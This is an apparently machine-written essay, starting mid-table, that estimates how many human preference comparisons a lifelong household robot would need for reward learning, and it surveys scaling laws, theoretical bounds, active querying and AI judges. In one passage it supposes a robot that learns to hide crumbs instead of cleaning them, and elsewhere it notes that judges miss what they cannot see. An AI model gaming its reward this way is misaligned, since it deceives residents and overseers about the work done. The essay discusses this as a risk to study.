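|---|---|---|
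| Constant Atari rate | 690,000 | 770 |
| Declining rate, one task for life | 15,400 | 17 |
| Declining rate, new task every year | 184,000 | 204 |
| Declining rate, new task every month | 1,040,000 | 1,150 |

The total therefore depends much more on how often the robot has to learn something new, and on how much carries over, than on how long it runs. Theorists have reached a similar conclusion about *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one wins. According to *ANACONDA* (2022), the achievable performance depends on how much preferences change, but counting the changes overstates how much they hurt performance. For example, if the resident switches to weak coffee, her old answers about cleaning are still useful.

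Each comparison could also take much longer in a home than in Atari, where a clip lasted 1.7 seconds. If people had to watch two one-minute clips for each comparison, 690,000 comparisons would take about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work.

The Atari system's reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would have enough influence. At the constant rate, a lifelong agent would collect that many in about a month, and its reward model would lose everything people had taught it before that month.

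### What more comparisons can buy

These estimates assume that the Atari level of performance is good enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and its starting policy. Gao and colleagues had already measured how performance depends on K, but they didn't find a clean formula for the amount of data.

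The proof uses a simplified world with a large pool of possible answers. Each answer's quality is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of the pool is suitable for each prompt. A policy with no information about quality gets an average answer.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy learns nothing about the others. At best, it can pick the highest-quality suitable answer among those that people compared, of which there are at most about 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve beats the average by no more than about σ√(2 log N), so

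gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The KL budget sets a separate limit, because a policy can't favor good answers without moving away from its starting policy. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so the policy can gain at most the smaller of the two.

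To show that a policy can come close to the data limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare each one with every other. This uses at most M comparisons and ranks all the answers, so the policy can pick the best suitable one. The gain falls short of the limit by a factor of about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. If judges make random errors, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well once M is large.

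When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires log M to be four times as large, so the number of comparisons, M, must be raised to the fourth power. If a gain took 1,000 comparisons, doubling it would take a trillion. Ignoring p and the constants, going from 15,400 lifetime comparisons to 690,000 would take 45 times the work and increase the gain by only about 18 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and the gold model scored the chosen answers.

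For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gain reached, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. The pattern held when random errors flipped a third of the labels, and when an idealized form of reinforcement learning replaced picking the best answer.

The fourth-power rule is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest model, a curve based on log M instead of √(log M) explained 99.0 percent of the variation, too similar to the preferred curve's fit to tell the two apart. If the log M curve were right, doubling the gain would require squaring M. Error-free tests with the two larger reward models, however, favored √(log M). All the fitted curves also include a constant, so the rule holds exactly only in the simplified world.

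A household robot is in a very different position from these language models. The formula implies that K should grow in step with log M, since a larger K risks overoptimization. For 690,000 comparisons, log M is about 13.4. A robot that started with random movements would use up a KL budget of 13.4 by turning nineteen fifty-fifty choices into fixed ones, which would hardly be enough to pick up a plate.

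The robot should be able to do better than this because its experiences are related. A judgment about one broken plate applies to most plates, whereas in the simplified world, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. The robot could also choose its questions based on earlier answers, which the proof doesn't allow. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive questions, real human labels and policy training to future work. Their result gives good reason to doubt that a huge increase in labels would greatly improve a reward model, but we can't use it to work out how many labels the robot needs.

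### What the theoretical bounds depend on

Learning theory asks how many comparisons guarantee that an agent's total reward comes within some margin ε of the best possible. If the agent must learn about every situation separately, the number is at least of the order of

S × A / ε²

where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives this lower bound. With 1,000 situations, ten actions and a margin of 0.1, it comes to about a million comparisons, ignoring constants. A home has far more than 1,000 situations, so a robot that learned about each one separately would never finish.

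Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The number of human comparisons that their method needs then grows as

κ² × d² / ε²

and also with a power of the number of steps in each run. It doesn't depend on how many situations there are or how complicated the world is. The agent first explores without any human feedback and learns how its actions affect the world. It then records pairs of runs that differ in informative ways, and only at that point do people compare them.

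This is encouraging for a lifelong agent, because the robot could learn how a dishwasher works without using any human feedback. Engineers could also reuse the recordings to learn a different reward. But if a new baby doubled the number of features that matter, the robot would need about four times as many comparisons. The method also requires the features to be known in advance, but the robot's concepts keep changing.

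The factor κ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices, and it grows exponentially with the largest total reward a run can have. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better clip 99.3 percent of the time when it is better by 5 points, and 99.8 percent of the time when it is better by 6. Telling a difference of 5 from a difference of 6 takes dozens of times as many answers as telling 0 from 1. Comparing whole runs can therefore be extremely inefficient if rewards add up over a long run.

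Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two actions in the same situation instead. The exponential factor then depends on how much reward a single bad action can lose, which is usually much less than the total reward of a run. But their proof assumes that people judge each action by its long-run value. The method needs fewer answers because each one requires more foresight, which a resident who doesn't know how salt affects blood pressure couldn't supply.

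Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found another way to avoid the exponential factor. If a language model's new answers are always compared with those of its original version, people soon prefer the new ones nearly every time, and their choices no longer show how to improve the model. The paper's algorithm periodically replaces the original version with a more recent one. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also obtains a polynomial bound, by changing how the algorithm samples answers.

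Another bound, from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), depends on how well the data cover individual situations and actions rather than whole runs. This matters for a lifelong agent because most individual situations in a home will recur, even though no two years will be the same. All these bounds omit constants and cover the worst case, so they are more useful for identifying what affects the number of comparisons needed than for estimating that number.

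### Choosing better questions

Engineers can reduce the amount of feedback needed by asking more informative questions. The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), where a language model trained with fewer than 20,000 comparisons reached the level that a standard method reached with 200,000. Like the 2017 system, this one selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, but it uses 100 small networks instead of three and chooses from sixteen answers to each prompt.

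For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree about the answer.

The team projects a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation, and a larger reward model made all the choices in place of people. We also can't just divide the lifetime estimate by ten, because the standard method in this test collected all its comparisons from the starting model, whereas the 2017 Atari system collected them throughout training. Its 5,500 comparisons probably already include part of the saving.

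*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting questions rather than choosing them at random. The study tested one selection method on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection didn't lead to answers that judges preferred more often, and it made each round of training take about twenty times as long. It did prevent some runs of the weakest model from losing general abilities.

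The two results may differ because the methods use different selection criteria. Asghari's program selects for disagreement among reward models. The method Oh and colleagues tested has no separate reward model and picks pairs in which the language model itself implies a large difference in quality, some of which may have obvious answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a different selection rule consistently beat other methods at predicting human choices in a public dataset, so the choice of rule seems to matter.

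An agent could also ask only when it needs help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm requested feedback only when its learning stalled or got worse. It learned to pick up a cube almost perfectly, with about half the feedback of an arm that always asked. This rule could fail badly over a lifetime if the agent measured progress by its reward model's score. A robot that had just discovered how to hide crumbs instead of cleaning them up would appear to be learning quickly and wouldn't ask for feedback.

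The comparisons a reward model is least certain about can also be the hardest for people. If the model rates both clips equally likely to be preferred, an answer from a judge who is wrong 10 percent of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information, compared with 0.12 bits if the judge is wrong 30 percent of the time. One clear question can therefore provide more information than four confusing ones. For this reason, *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of robot clips with visibly different movements. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) similarly uses questions that are informative but that people can answer with confidence. Both approaches improve the labels, but they result in fewer questions about the subtle cases, where Byrnes expects an agent to learn what it can get away with.

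### Labels and rewards from elsewhere

Automatic labels, such as those that Ibarz and colleagues made from expert recordings, need no extra human judgments, but they become wrong once the agent surpasses the expert. A reward model can also label the pairs of clips it is already confident about, which is called semi-supervised learning. This extends existing judgments to more clips, but it also spreads any mistakes the model is confident about.

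Another option is to start from a reward that is roughly right. *Residual Reward Models* begins with a hand-written reward and uses human comparisons only to learn a correction. When five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window, 400 comparisons were enough for this method, while PEBBLE struggled with the same number. The volunteers still made one comparison per 500 steps, about eighteen times the Atari rate, which again shows that the rate for one task is an unreliable guide to the rate for another.

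The household robot could start each new task with the reward model from an earlier task or a general one trained on many robots. If the reward model already penalizes breaking things because of its training on dishwashing, people wouldn't have to give that feedback again for dusting. Transfer could bring the total number of comparisons for a lifetime of monthly new tasks much closer to the 15,400 for a single task. It would also carry over mistakes, so a reward model that didn't penalize crumbs left behind the fridge probably wouldn't penalize dust left there either.

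### AI judges

AI judges are the most obvious source of cheap labels, but they can't simply replace people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies the use of one language model to evaluate another, with a smaller set of true labels to correct the judge's bias. The paper proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this method can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. The savings were even smaller in practice.

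The theorem is about measuring performance, not training a reward model, so it doesn't directly limit how far a lifelong agent could reduce its need for human feedback. If a similar limit did apply, people would still have to make at least 345,000 of the 690,000 comparisons. A judge clearly better than the robot could reduce that number further, but engineers would need such a judge throughout the robot's life.

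AI judges also make errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that an answer's style influenced five models far more than the order of the answers did. Stronger judges are less biased, but they still show some bias. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), GPT-3.5-Turbo had an overall bias rate of 35 percent, compared with 10 to 12 percent for three more capable models.

Correcting a judge model's bias can create another problem. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two other recent models as judges on pairs in which the worse answer had more impressive citations. The judges chose the worse answer up to 50.5 percent of the time. Strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero, but the judges then called some pairs ties even though people had confirmed that one answer was better.

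An AI judge's bias may also reflect something people care about. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of news summaries in which people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Correcting an AI judge's preference for length lowered its success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. In a home, an AI judge might prefer kitchens that look tidy. Engineers would have to ask people how much of that preference was a mistake, which would use up some of the labels they had hoped to save.

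### Is the number of labels the real limit?

If people can judge the robot's behavior from short clips, the number of labels doesn't look like the main obstacle. Even a million four-second answers would take less than ten minutes a day over twenty years, and a company could share answers about broken plates among thousands of robots. Only the resident can say how she likes her coffee, but she could probably manage a few questions a day. The number of labels becomes a serious limit if each judgment requires minutes of viewing, or if the robot's tasks change so often that earlier answers rarely apply to new ones.

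More labels help when judges make independent, random errors. If nine people each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if judges can't see part of the result, such as the floor behind a fridge, even nine thousand of them would all make the same error, and their labels would only raise the reward model's confidence in it.

Even error-free feedback doesn't always determine the reward function. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that several reward functions can generally explain the same feedback. For example, if every counter in the clips either looks clean and is free of germs or looks dirty and has germs, no number of comparisons will show whether the reward should depend on how the counter looks or on whether it has germs.

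Asghari and colleagues' method greatly reduced the amount of human feedback needed, but they expect people to find comparisons too difficult as AI systems produce more complex work. They suggest that an AI could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. This would take longer per answer, and the person would have to be able to catch a misleading explanation.

Fewer but better-informed judgments may therefore be a better use of people's time. The 770 hours needed for 690,000 quick comparisons is also enough for about 4,600 ten-minute inspections, or four or five a week for twenty years. An inspector could move the fridge, test the counter for germs and ask the resident how she has been feeling. Nobody has tested whether the inspections or the quick comparisons would train a better reward model.
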